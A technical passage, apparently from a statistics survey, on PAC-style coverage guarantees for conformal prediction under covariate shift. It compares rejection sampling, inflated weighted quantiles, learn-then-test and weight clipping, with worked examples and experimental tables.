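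On ImageNet-C13, weighted conformal prediction missed 11.1% of the labels with 67 labels per set, while the PAC method with interval weights missed 6.1% with 36. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees an average miss rate of at most 10% when the weights are right, so 11.1% suggests that its weights were inaccurate. It used the classifier's raw odds, whereas the PAC method used binned weights. The experiment does not show how weighted conformal prediction would have done with the binned weights.

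Interval weights gave the smallest sets among the reliable methods on average over the nine shifts, but not on DomainNet. Rejection sampling with the raw odds, without intervals, also kept its error below 10% in every row, and its sets were smaller in all seven DomainNet rows, for example 28 labels instead of 40 on sketches. Its overall average was larger because it returned all 1,000 labels for both ImageNet targets. Averaged over the nine rows, the sets contained 12% of the possible labels with interval weights, 32% with raw odds and 56% with the baseline. (Park and colleagues print much lower averages of 0.5%, 2.6% and 3.4%, which do not match their own rows but give the same order.) Raw odds have no guarantee, however, and an analyst without target labels could not have known that they would work on DomainNet.

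A simulation gave a cleaner test because the true weights were known. The source and target were normal distributions in 2,048 dimensions that differed only in the spread of the first variable, and the largest weight was 5. With the true weights, rejection sampling kept the miss rate below the permitted 1%. With raw odds, the miss rate was close to zero, so the sets were far too large. Interval weights also met the limit and produced smaller sets than the raw odds did.

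### The smoothness condition

The PAC guarantee depends on every true weight lying in its interval. For smooth densities, Park and colleagues show that sufficiently small bins satisfy the condition for any chosen E, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Their inputs were network features with 2,048 dimensions. Even splitting each dimension in two would produce 2^2048 bins, and the calibration sets had at most 50,000 images. The ten bins are therefore a heuristic that groups inputs with similar classifier scores, in the hope that their weights are also similar.

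If the classifier fails to detect a difference, the intervals can be wrong however much data the analyst has. Suppose half of the source inputs in the bin above have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 5. The average is 3, and the interval from 2.6 to 3.5 contains neither weight. Suppose also that the sets miss 20% of the inputs with weight 5 and none of the others. The inputs with weight 5 make up 25% of the target, so the misses add 5 percentage points to the target miss rate. The same misses make up 1% of all source inputs, and the worst-case rule gives them a weight of at most 3.5, so it allows for 3.5 points instead of 5. More data would narrow the interval around 3 and increase the shortfall.

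If misses are equally common in both halves of the bin, the binned weights do no harm, but unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this.

Choosing E is no easier, because computing it would require estimating densities in 2,048 dimensions, and Park and colleagues describe no systematic way to set it. They tried several values and found that even E = 0 kept the miss rate below the limit, which suggests that the ten bins worked well on these images. But they checked this with labelled target images, which an analyst in the intended setting does not have. They list a rigorous way of estimating E as future work.

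Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) argue in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* that relying on a known ratio or a smoothness bound "may not always be practical". They also prove that finite-sample PAC sets cannot be informative without some assumption about the shift.

If the weights really are constant within each bin, the guarantee is valid, but the remaining uncertainty about the weights can still make guarantees much harder to certify. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related guarantee for a system that may decline to answer. The system must answer at least a stated share of the target queries, and at most a stated share of its answers may be wrong. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure could certify both requirements in 583 when it had the true weights, but in only 8 when the weights were estimated in groups fixed beforehand.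 Neither version issued a false certificate.

### What 100 trials can show

A failure probability of δ = 0.00001 is too small for these experiments to check. Even if none of 100 independent trials had a miss rate above 10%, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability would be about 3%, or 3,000 times the stated δ. Lowering the limit to 0.00001 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The ImageNet trials were also not independent, because each calibration set of 20,000 images came from the same pool of 25,000, so any two sets shared at least 15,000. The experiments support the method's average behaviour on nine targets, but the confidence level depends on the proof.

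### Targets outside the source

For the two ImageNet targets, the assumptions can hold only in the network's features. A distorted or adversarially altered photograph has practically no chance of appearing among the originals, so the density ratio on raw images does not exist. Training the network to produce similar features for both populations can create the overlap that a ratio requires. But covariate shift must then hold for the features too, and training on unlabelled target images does not ensure this. A network could map distorted dogs and original wolves to the same features, and we could not estimate how often this happens by reweighting the wolves.

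On the adversarial images, most of the improvement came from adapting the network. A network trained only on the original images misclassified 99.97% of the adversarial ones, while the adapted network misclassified 28%. With the adapted network, even unweighted sets missed the true label for only 9.0% of images, and they had 5.5 labels on average, compared with 13.9 for sets built with interval weights. The adapted network had seen unlabelled examples of this attack during training, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attack that appears only after calibration.

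### Two analysts with the same data

Rejection sampling makes the prediction sets depend on the random numbers V_i as well as on the data. To measure this effect, Pournaderi fixed a calibration set of 5,000 examples and ran the known-weights procedure 300 times with new random numbers, for α = δ = 0.05. The table combines results from two calibration sets for each of three simulated shifts, and compares the widths of the prediction sets with those from a weighted method that keeps every example and uses no random numbers.

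| Shift | B | Examples left on average | Coverage over the reruns | Width relative to the method without random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild tilt of one variable | 4 | about 1,230 | 94.4% to 96.9% | 0.92 to 1.05 |
| Rare subgroup, from 0.05% of the source to 1% of the target | 21 | about 240 | 93.3% to 99.3% | 0.83 to 1.37 |
| Shifted mean of a normal variable | 33 | about 150 | 92.7% to 99.6% | 0.76 to 1.41 |

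For the larger shifts, one analyst could get an interval more than 1.6 times as wide as another's from identical data. Pournaderi found that coverage varied about as much with the random numbers as with the choice of calibration set. These runs used the true weights, but interval weights do not remove the dependence on random numbers, because they use the same kind of random draw.

The guarantee limits the share of failures over calibration samples and random numbers together, so for one calibration set, the share of draws that lead to too many misses can be well above δ, as long as it is lower for others. The guarantee also covers only a single draw. An analyst who repeats the procedure and keeps the narrowest sets will tend to select draws with too little coverage, so they have to fix the random seed before looking at any results.

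## Can a PAC guarantee be had without discarding calibration data?

Rejection sampling gives a PAC guarantee, but it keeps on average only one in every B calibration examples, where B is the largest weight. The weighted quantile uses every example but has no PAC guarantee of its own. In simulations by Pournaderi with smooth shifts and exact weights, the weighted quantile's miss rate exceeded the permitted 5% for 48% to 53% of calibration sets. Raising the target coverage level can lower that share to δ, if the analyst can work out how much to raise it.

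Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the miss rate is at most

α + B√(2 log(4/δ)/m) + 2C√(B/m).

The constant C is unknown, so an analyst cannot use this bound to certify a particular prediction set. Even if C were 0, the bound would often be too loose. For B = 4, m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the middle term alone is 26 percentage points. The bound is loose partly because the proof controls the error of the weighted score distribution at all thresholds simultaneously, although the analyst uses only one.

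### One sum instead of every threshold

Assume that scores are continuous and that the analyst computes a single weighted quantile for all test inputs, at the inflated level β = 1 − α + γ. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi then needs to control the error at only one fixed threshold, t*, whose target miss rate is exactly α. The analyst does not know t*, but it does not depend on the calibration sample.

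1. If the chosen threshold misses more than a share α of the target, it must be below t*.
2. The calibration examples with scores up to the chosen threshold hold at least a share β of the total weight. Their scores are all below t*, so the examples below t* also hold at least a share β.
3. Let I_i be 1 if example i has a score below t* and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the total weight and moving everything to one side, step 2 becomes U_1 + … + U_m ≥ 0, where U_i = w(X_i)(I_i − β).
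4. Weighting turns source averages into target averages, so the expected value of each U_i is (1 − α) − β = −γ.

A failure therefore requires the average of m independent, bounded numbers to exceed its expected value by at least γ, and a single concentration inequality bounds the probability of this. The total weight is also random, but it needs no separate bound because step 3 removes the division by it.

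Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the U_i, which is B, and bounds the failure probability by exp(−2mγ²/B²). For α = δ = 0.05 and B = 4, the analyst needs about 9,600 calibration examples to keep the required inflation below five percentage points. At five points or more, the target level would reach 100% and the set would have to contain every label. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which lowers the requirement to about 1,100 examples.

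### Which weights set the inflation

A covered example contributes w(1 − β) to the sum, which is only a few percent of its weight. A missed example contributes −wβ, which is nearly all of it. The variance therefore depends mostly on the weights of the missed examples. These make up a share α of the target population, but the analyst doesn't know which inputs they are. In the worst case they are the inputs with the largest weights. Two averages describe this worst case:

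- K² is the average weight over the whole target population. It equals the source average of w², which is one plus the chi-squared divergence.
- H is the average weight over the share α of the target population where the weights are largest.

H is at least K² and at most B. With these averages, Bernstein's inequality becomes

P(miss rate > α) ≤ exp(−mγ² / [2α²K² + 2(1 − 2α + 2γ)αH + ⅔(αB + γ)γ]).

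Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a quadratic equation for γ. When m is large, γ is approximately √(2σ² log(1/δ)/m), where σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)αH. The largest weight B appears only in the last term of the denominator, which matters less as m grows and γ shrinks. B is also multiplied by α in that term, because only covered examples can increase the sum, each by at most (1 − β)B.

As before, the guarantee also holds for the full weighted procedure at the same inflated level. In Pournaderi's simulations with rare large weights, another concentration inequality, Bentkus's, reduced the inflation by a further 9% to 12%.

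### A rare subgroup

Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and the two populations are otherwise alike. The weight is 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside it, so B = 21. Let α = δ = 0.05 and m = 5,000, so that the calibration set contains 2.5 members of the subgroup on average.

The 5% of the target with the largest weights consists of the subgroup, which is 1.05% of the target and has weight 21, and another 3.95% with weight 0.99. Their average weight is H = (1.05 × 21 + 3.95 × 0.99)/5 ≈ 5.2, a quarter of B. K² is only 1.2, and σ² is 0.24. If every missed example could have weight 21, σ² would be 1.0.

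| Method | Inflation | Share of misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted quantile, using K² and H | 1.7 points | 3.3% of the calibration weight |
| Weighted quantile, Pournaderi's formula with B alone | 5.5 points | none, so the set contains every label |
| Rejection sampling | n/a | 6 of about 238 examples, or 2.5% |

The analyst who uses the tail average H raises the level from 95% to about 96.7%. The formula with B alone is infeasible because it evaluates the variance at the original miss rate α instead of α − γ, the smaller miss rate of the inflated level. Solving the underlying inequality at α − γ gives an inflation of 4.0 points, so a level of 99% would be enough. This inflation is still more than twice the roughly 1.7 points needed with H.

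### How much caution is unavoidable

Pournaderi also proves a lower bound for every rule that sets one threshold from the calibration data, including randomised rules that know the exact weights. If m is at least B²/(4αK²) and a rule meets the PAC requirement with δ ≤ 1/4, there is a distribution of scores for which its miss rate is at most

α − (1/(4√2)) √(K²α(1 − α)/m)

with probability at least 1/2 − δ. In other words, any rule that is safe for all score distributions must sometimes be too cautious.

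The proof compares two worlds. In the first, scores have the same distribution at every input. In the second, some probability moves from below the correct threshold to above it, in proportion to each input's weight. A threshold low enough to avoid excess caution in the first world produces prediction sets that miss the true label too often in the second. The change is small enough that no method can reliably tell the two worlds apart from m source examples. Because the change is proportional to the weight, most of it falls on inputs that are common in the target but rare in the calibration data.

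The result shows that the error cannot shrink faster than 1/√m and that a larger chi-squared divergence makes the problem harder for every such rule. It gives little information about the size of the inflation in practice. In the subgroup example, the unavoidable caution is only 0.06 percentage points, while the analyst inflates by 1.7 percentage points. The inflation formula also contains H where the lower bound contains the smaller K², which makes the inflation about twice as large here. The two scales agree when every weight is either 0 or B, because then K² = H = B.

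For the weighted quantile itself, H cannot be replaced by a smaller quantity without further assumptions. As m grows, m times the variance of the quantile's miss rate approaches σ² if the misses fall on the inputs with the largest weights. If the weights are unrelated to the scores, it approaches α(1 − α)K², which is 0.057 instead of 0.24 in the example. The certificate has to allow for the worst case because it must hold wherever the misses fall.

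In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi shows that the corrected threshold described earlier, which uses the known average weight of one, has a lower large-sample variance than the usual threshold unless weight and coverage are uncorrelated in the target population. If the misses in the subgroup example fell on the largest weights, the formula would give a reduction from 0.24 to about 0.04. This is a large-sample figure, and the actual result may be far from it when the calibration set has two or three subgroup members. The correction has no finite-sample PAC guarantee so far, so it cannot replace the inflated quantile when such a guarantee is required.

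The same work shows that the weighted score distribution's error shrinks at the rate 1/√m if and only if the chi-squared divergence is finite. The largest weight can be infinite, but the finite-sample certificate still requires a known B.

### When each weight has an interval

The weighted quantile can also use the interval weights of Park and colleagues, without their random draws. With the same worst-case choice of weights at each threshold, the share of coverage is

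(lower weights of covered examples) / (lower weights of covered examples + upper weights of missed examples).

This share is never higher than the one computed with the true weights, so the resulting threshold is at least as high as the true-weight threshold, and the PAC guarantee for the true-weight threshold also holds for it. The analyst computes the inflation using the largest upper end in place of B.

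In the earlier day-and-night example with interval weights, the misses account for 8.5% of the weight under the true weights and 9.9% under the worst ends of the intervals, the same share as in the rejection-sampling version. The analyst must then add about two percentage points, calculated from B alone, so the misses may account for only about 8% of the weight. The Clopper–Pearson rule allowed misses on 8.5% of the remaining images, so keeping all the data gives a slightly stricter test for this mild shift.

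Pournaderi also gives an observable limit on how conservative the intervals make the threshold. The limit is twice the ratio of the summed interval widths to the summed lower ends. The conservative threshold is no higher than the true-weight threshold at a level raised by this amount. In the day-and-night case, the limit is 31 percentage points, but the weighted miss share actually rose by only 1.4 points, so a large limit does not necessarily mean that the sets are poor.

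This version requires the weight intervals to be computed without the calibration inputs, which the method of Park and colleagues does not require. It also still requires every true weight to lie in its interval, and using ten bins cannot guarantee that.

### Certificates from unlabelled source inputs

An analyst may know the weight function w and its maximum B but not K² and H, because these are population averages. The analyst can compute upper confidence limits for them from unlabelled source inputs. The inflation grows with both averages, so overestimating them is safe.

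For K², the analyst needs a limit on the source average of w². For H, Pournaderi uses the inequality

αH ≤ αs + E_P[w(X) × max(w(X) − s, 0)],

which holds for any non-negative number s and is an equality at the best s. The procedure splits the source inputs into two halves. The first half chooses s and, if the analyst wants to clip the weights, the cap. The second half supplies the confidence limits. Because the choices don't depend on the second half, the limits remain valid. The analyst reserves part of δ for the chance that a limit is wrong and computes the inflation with the rest.

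The simulations used 5,000 calibration examples and α = δ = 0.05, with a fifth of δ allotted to the confidence limits. The table gives the median extra width of the intervals over those from the plain weighted quantile. The middle columns use estimated averages without clipping. The column with exact averages also uses the best cap.

| Shift | B | 10,000 source inputs | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Exact averages | Rejection sampling |
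|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth tilt of one variable | 4 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 7–8% | 5–6% |
| Rare subgroup | 21 | 29% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 18–19% |
| Shifted mean of a normal variable | 33 | 44% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 24–25% |

When B is 4, estimating the averages makes almost no difference. The rare subgroup needs far more data because the half of a 10,000-input sample used to compute the limits contains only 2.5 subgroup members on average. Rejection sampling requires only B, so it gives narrower intervals than the weighted quantile until the source sample is large. For the subgroup, the two methods give intervals of about equal width at 100,000 source inputs, and the weighted quantile gives narrower ones at a million.

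The estimation error becomes comparable to σ² when the second half has roughly B²log(1/η)/σ² inputs, where η is the failure probability allowed for each limit. This is about 10,000 inputs for both of the larger shifts, and making the error negligible takes 10 to 100 times as many. Such numbers can be realistic because unlabeled source inputs are often easy to collect.

The certificate covers uncertainty about the averages of a known weight function but not errors in the function itself, which can shift the miss rate by up to Δ, the discrepancy between the true and implied score distributions. The largest weight in the source sample cannot replace B, because a rarer input may have a larger weight.

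### Testing thresholds with weighted losses

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, use another method that keeps all the calibration data. They extend "learn then test", a framework that chooses a threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. Each calibration example has a loss, which for prediction sets is 1 if the set misses the label and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the loss by w(X_i) gives a number between 0 and B whose average over the source distribution equals the miss rate on the target distribution.

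For prediction sets, the procedure works through a list of thresholds fixed in advance:

1. Start with the highest threshold, which gives the largest sets.
2. Test the hypothesis that its target miss rate is above α, using the average weighted loss.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, reject the hypothesis and move to the next lower threshold.
4. Stop at the first hypothesis that the test does not reject, and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, output every label.

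The procedure needs no correction for multiple tests. Miss rates rise as the threshold falls, so once one threshold on the list is too low, all later ones are too. The procedure can therefore end with an invalid threshold only if it accepts the first one that is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

There are several ways to compute the p-value. The Hoeffding–Bentkus version divides every weighted loss by B, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and compares the average with α/B. It takes the smaller of Hoeffding's bound and e ≈ 2.72 times a binomial probability. The empirical Bernstein version adapts to the variance of the weighted losses. It accepts a threshold if

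R + s√(2 log(2/δ)/m) + 7B log(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)) ≤ α,

where R is the average weighted loss and s its sample standard deviation. This version can benefit when misses rarely fall on large weights, which the worst-case average H ignores. But the last term is costly in small samples. In the subgroup example it uses up 3.6 of the permitted 5 percentage points before the analyst has counted a single miss.

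Almeida and colleagues prefer a p-value based on betting. A hypothetical gambler bets against the hypothesis on one calibration example after another, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. A large gain is therefore evidence that the miss rate is below α. The result can depend on the order of the examples, so an analyst has to fix the order in advance.

The framework can control losses other than missed labels. On a synthetic fraud-detection task, Almeida and colleagues limited the false positive rate while trying to catch as much fraud as possible. On an image-classification task, they limited the miss rate while trying to keep prediction sets small. Their method was consistently less conservative than rejection-sampling baselines on both tasks, missing fewer frauds overall and producing smaller sets. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also derives a guarantee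 from weighted losses, for any bounded loss that changes monotonically with the threshold. It also limits how far the risk can fall below its target.

### A comparison under smooth shifts

Pournaderi compared these approaches with 2,000 calibration examples and α = δ = 0.05. The simulated data were the same as in the experiment with two ratio estimators, except that the target density was proportional to exp(cx₁) with c = 0, 1, 2 or 3 instead of just 2. All methods had the exact weights, and the weighted quantile also had the exact averages. The table gives the median extra width relative to the plain weighted quantile across 1,000 trials.

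| B | Inflated quantile, Bernstein | Inflated quantile, Bentkus | Rejection sampling | Learn then test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | Learn then test, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no shift) | 8.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| 2.3 | 11.2% | 9.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 16.0% |
| 4.1 | 15.3% | 13.1% | 9.6% | 13.4% | 22.9% |
| 6.0 | 19.5% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 17.1% | 31.7% |

Rejection sampling gave the narrowest sets in every row, although at B = 6 it kept only about 330 of the 2,000 examples. It uses most of the permitted failure rate because its Clopper–Pearson limit is based on the exact binomial distribution. It failed in 3% to 5% of trials, compared with at most 1.2% for the Bentkus-inflated quantile. Concentration inequalities like Bentkus's are more conservative because they must hold for every distribution with the same range and variance. For B = 4.1, the smallest inflation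 that would have worked in these trials added 5.8% to the width, less than half of what the Bentkus certificate added.

The results of Almeida and colleagues suggest the opposite, but Pournaderi did not test the betting p-value they prefer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether learn then test at its best beats rejection sampling on these shifts.

The weighted quantile can also gain little from its tail average under the smooth shifts, because many target inputs have weights near the maximum. When B is 4.1, H is 4.0. Pournaderi compares the leading terms for small α and finds that, at δ = 0.05, the unclipped weighted quantile should need less inflation than rejection sampling when H is below about 0.45B. At δ = 0.01 the limit rises to 0.59B, because the concentration inequality is less conservative relative to the exact binomial tail at stricter confidence levels. H is at least 97%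 of B for the smooth tilts, far above both limits, and 25% of B for the rare subgroup, well below them.

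## How wide do the sets become when the shift is strong?

Prediction sets can be wide under a shift because the model makes larger errors on target inputs, a few calibration examples hold most of the weight, or the guarantee requires a margin for sampling error and uncertain weights. A regression version of the day-and-night example shows how much each can widen the sets.

Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on daytime images and 2 on night-time images. As before, night-time images make up 10% of the source and half of the target. The analyst has 10,000 calibration images and sets α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The score is the absolute error, so each interval is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

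| How the analyst sets the threshold | Typical threshold | Target miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source scores, no weights | 1.81 | 21.8% |
| Exact 90% point of the target scores | 2.62 | 10% |
| PAC, with 10,000 labelled target images | 2.67 | 9.5% |
| PAC, rejection sampling with exact weights | 2.74 | 8.9% |
| PAC, rejection sampling with weight intervals | 2.94 | 7.2% |

The last row uses the same weight intervals as the earlier worked example.

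Harder inputs account for most of the increase, raising the threshold by 45%. No method with a single threshold can avoid this, because any lower threshold would miss more than 10% of the target. A better model or a score that adapts to the input could reduce the increase. For example, dividing each error by its standard deviation gives intervals that extend 1.64 to either side by day and 3.29 at night, which averages 2.47 on the target.

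The other increases in set size are smaller here. The PAC margin would add 2% even with labelled target images. Having only about 2,000 images left after rejection sampling adds 3%, and uncertain weights add 7%. More calibration data, sharper inequalities and better weight estimates can reduce these increases.

The results on DomainNet infographics are similar. Weighted conformal prediction sets already contained 165 labels each without a PAC margin, compared with 216 with interval weights. Under stronger shifts, however, having too few useful calibration examples can become the main problem.

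### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted points that would carry about as much information as the weighted sample. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

effective size = (w_1 + … + w_m)² / (w_1² + … + w_m²).

The effective sample size is m when all the weights are equal and about 1 when one example holds nearly all the weight. The true weights average one over the source, so for large m the effective sample size approaches m/K², where K² is the mean squared weight. K² is also one plus the chi-squared divergence, so a divergence of 9 reduces the effective sample size to a tenth of m. In the day-and-night example, K² is 2.8, so 10,000 images give an effective sample size of about 3,600. Rejection sampling keeps only about 2,000 images, because it divides m by the largest weight rather than by K².

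The formula doesn't take the scores into account, so it is only a rough guide to how much coverage varies between calibration samples. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same K² of 16/7, for which the formula gives 10,000 examples an effective sample size of 4,375. At a 90% level, that figure is correct when the weights are unrelated to the scores. Coverage varies as much as it would with about 3,700 unweighted examples when the large weights fall on high scores, and with about 7,900 when they fall on low scores.

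### A shifted normal distribution

Let the input be standard normal in the source and normal with mean d and standard deviation 1 in the target. The density ratio is

w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2),

so w(x)² = exp(2dx − d²). The source average of exp(2dx) is exp(2d²), which makes the mean squared weight exp(d²).

The table shows this for 10,000 calibration examples. The last two columns use calibration inputs at evenly spaced quantiles of the source distribution to approximate a typical sample. The final column shows the result of the rule for all-label sets at α = 0.1.

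| Shift d | Mean squared weight | Effective size, from exp(d²) | Effective size, from the sample | Target inputs with all-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 3,700 | almost none |
| 2 | 55 | 183 | 310 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 | 31 | 21% |

A shift of three standard deviations can also build up from many small ones. When coordinates are independent, their squared shifts add, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 coordinates gives d² = 100 × 0.09 = 9, or d = 3. A shift in only one of those coordinates would reduce the effective sample size by less than 9%.

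With so few effective points, a single example can determine the threshold. In the sample for d = 3, the example with the largest weight holds 15% of the total. The others hold 85%, so at a 90% level the threshold cannot be below that example's score. If the model does badly on that example, every set becomes wide. An example with a low score has less influence, because it would need at least 90% of the weight to lower the threshold to its own score.

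### Why the computed effective size can look too good

For d = 3, the effective size computed from the sample is 31, but the population mean squared weight gives an effective size of 1. Most of that mean comes from inputs near 2d = 6, and only about one source input in a billion is above 6. The largest of 10,000 source inputs is usually near 3.9, so the sample calculation leaves out the weights that contribute most to the mean.

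The problem is more severe in Wang and Goel's corner example. Suppose the corner holds one in a million source inputs and a tenth of target inputs. Its weight is then about 100,000, and the weight elsewhere is about 0.9. With 10,000 calibration examples, there is a 99% chance that none falls in the corner. In that case all the calibration weights are equal, and the effective size computed from them is 10,000. But the mean squared weight over the source distribution is about 10,000, so the true effective size is about 1.

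In the remaining 1% of samples, at least one example falls in the corner and takes more than 90% of the total weight. In Wang and Goel's construction, the corner also has the lowest scores. The single-threshold version of the method then sets its threshold so low that it covers only inputs in the corner, and coverage drops to about 10% even though the analyst knows every weight exactly.

A low effective size is therefore a reliable warning, but safety is hard to infer from a high one. Unlabelled target inputs are a better check, because the average weight over the target also equals K². In the corner example, a tenth of the target inputs have a weight of 100,000, so even a small target sample would reveal the problem. The check still depends on accurate weights for those inputs, and estimated weights are least reliable where source inputs are rare.

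### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap b by b. This limits the influence of any one example and lowers the variance of the threshold, but the weighted data then represent a slightly different population from the target. The bias is the average weight that the cap removes:

bias(b) = E_P[max(w(X) − b, 0)] = 1 − E_P[min(w(X), b)].

In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi shows that the total variation distance between the target and the clipped population is at most the bias from clipping the weights at b. An analyst can therefore compensate for clipping by raising the coverage level by that bias. The bias equals the total variation distance between source and target at b = 1 and is zero when b equals the largest weight, B.

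Clipping adds little bias when the large weights cover little of the target distribution. For the rare subgroup with a weight of 21, a cap of 1 removes nearly all of the extra weight and adds a bias of one percentage point. In the day-and-night example, the large weights cover half of the target distribution, and even a cap of 3 adds a bias of 20 points. An analyst who wants 90% coverage cannot offset this bias by raising the nominal level, because the level would have to be 110%.

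Wang and Goel give an example in which clipping helps although the weights have no upper limit. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, and w(x) = 1/(2√x), so the mean squared weight is infinite. The weight is at least t with probability 1/(4t²), and integrating this probability from the cap b upwards gives a bias of 1/(4b). A cap of 25 therefore lowers coverage by one percentage point and gives 10,000 examples an effective sample size of about 4,400. A cap of 250 lowers coverage by 0.1 points but reduces the effective size to about 3,000. Without weights, the loss of coverage could be as large as 25 points.

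### Clipped weights from estimated ratios

If the ratio is unknown, an analyst could estimate it and then clip the result. But a few extreme values may already have distorted the whole fitted function. Wang and Goel's *clipped least-squares importance fitting* puts the cap inside the fit instead. Their full procedure, clipped weighted conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Choose a cap b and a set of candidate ratio functions. Replace each candidate v by min(v, b), and pick the one with the lowest least-squares objective on unlabelled source and target inputs.
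2. Estimate the bias as one minus the average fitted weight on a separate sample of source inputs.
3. Compute the weighted quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α + estimated bias + 5ε, where ε is an allowance for estimation error.

For groups with equal sample sizes, the first step gives each group the ratio of its target count to its source count, capped at b. For linear models, the capped problem is no longer convex, so a solver may not find the best fit.

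The guarantee includes a misspecification term r, which measures how far the best capped candidate is from the capped true ratio. It is the difference between their values of the least-squares objective. If the samples are large enough, then for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples, target coverage lies between

1 − α − 2√(2r) and 1 − α + 2 bias(b) + 12ε + 2√(2r).

The upper limit shows that the method does not reach its coverage by returning every label. The required number of calibration examples depends on the cap, not on the higher moments of the true weights, but it is still impractically large. With the constants in the proof, the method needs 35 million labelled examples for a cap of 5, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. For a known clipped ratio, Pournaderi's inflation works with a few thousand.

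The procedure does not correct for r, and the analyst cannot estimate it. Because of the square root, even r = 0.001 lowers the guaranteed coverage by 8.9 percentage points. If the candidates cannot represent the shift, the inflation in step 3 accounts for clipping and sampling error but not for error in the shape of the ratio.

### Clipping in practice

Wang and Goel tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of 203,029 wildlife-camera photographs of 182 species. In each of 30 trials, they used 20 camera locations from the training data as the source and 20 new locations as the target. They fitted linear weight functions on the last layer of an image model and aimed for 80% coverage.

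Unweighted sets covered clearly less than 80% on average. Weighted conformal prediction, the clipped version and a competing method based on regularised quantile regression all averaged close to 80%, and the clipped version varied least between trials. Its average coverage stayed near the target with smaller caps but was significantly too low with caps of 40 and 80. A higher cap reduces clipping bias, so the likely cause is error in the fitted weights. Wang and Goel report no set sizes for this experiment.

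One experiment measured interval widths on data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities. For each of four racial groups, the source contained the communities where the group's share of the population was at or below the median, and the target contained the rest. For the shifts in the Hispanic and Asian shares, clipping kept average coverage close to 80% with little variation, while the coverage of weighted conformal prediction varied widely. Clipping at 5 gave some of the narrowest intervals, and clipping at 80 gave some of the widest.

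For the shift in the Black share, the prediction sets greatly undercovered when the weight caps were small, and only high caps and unclipped weights did better. This is the opposite of the iWildCam result. Wang and Goel suggest that the candidate functions did not capture this shift. They also split each dataset at the median of the variable that defines the shift, so source and target do not overlap in that variable, and weighting relies entirely on the network's hidden layer.

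They advise against choosing the cap by cross-validation because the objective is unstable when the cap is high. They instead add a penalty proportional to the cap. In a simulation with 200 variables, one penalty strength worked well across sample sizes, but they found it by comparing the fitted weights with the true ones.

### Certified widths on four datasets

Clipping also works with the PAC methods when the weights are known. For the inflated weighted quantile, the analyst clips the weights at a cap b and lowers the permitted miss rate by the distance between the target and the clipped population. Clipped rejection sampling lowers the miss rate in the same way and keeps each example with probability w/b, or with certainty if its weight w exceeds b. The analyst must choose b from the weights alone, without using the calibration data, so that the choice does not affect the guarantee.

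Pournaderi compared these methods on four regression datasets from the UCI repository. The predictor was a random forest, α was 0.1 and δ was 0.05. Pournaderi created each shift by exponentially tilting the inputs, then made a second version by scaling the tilt down until the largest weight was 4. The table gives the median extra width compared with the uninflated weighted quantile. The quantile columns use Bentkus's inequality.

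| Dataset | Calibration examples | B | Inflated quantile | Inflated quantile, clipped | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 3,000 | 57.6 | 44% | 42% | 47% | 35% |
| Abalone | 2,000 | 43.9 | 78% | 75% | 94% | 51% |
| Concrete | 500 | 7.1 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Power plant | 4,000 | 13.2 | 9% | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| Wine quality | 3,000 | 4 | 7% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
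| Abalone | 2,000 | 4 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Concrete | 500 | 4 | 42% | 42% | 41% | 32% |
| Power plant | 4,000 | 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest sets in every row, though sometimes by a negligible amount. Clipping helped most on the strong shifts, where a lower cap on the weights lets the method keep more examples. On the concrete data, the increase in width stayed above 30% even for the mild shift, because there were only 500 calibration examples.

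Learn Then Test with the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value produced sets at least as wide as those from the inflated quantile in every row. With the empirical Bernstein p-value, it returned every label on three of the four stronger shifts.

These percentages measure only the margin over the reference set. The reference set already has the larger threshold that harder target inputs require, so an interval 8% wider than the reference can still be much wider than it was on the source.

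### Rare inputs with large weights

The UCI shifts put large weights on a sizeable part of the target. Pournaderi also simulated four shifts in which the largest weights are rare. In three of them, a small subgroup becomes more common. In the fourth, the mean of a normal input moves by one standard deviation, and the input is cut off at four standard deviations so that the weights have a maximum. The table gives the median extra width for α = δ = 0.05 with exact weights.

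| Shift | Calibration examples | Inflated quantile, clipped | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped | Source scores with an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup at 1% of target, B = 21 | 2,000 | 13.5% | 36.8% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| | 5,000 | 9.5% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
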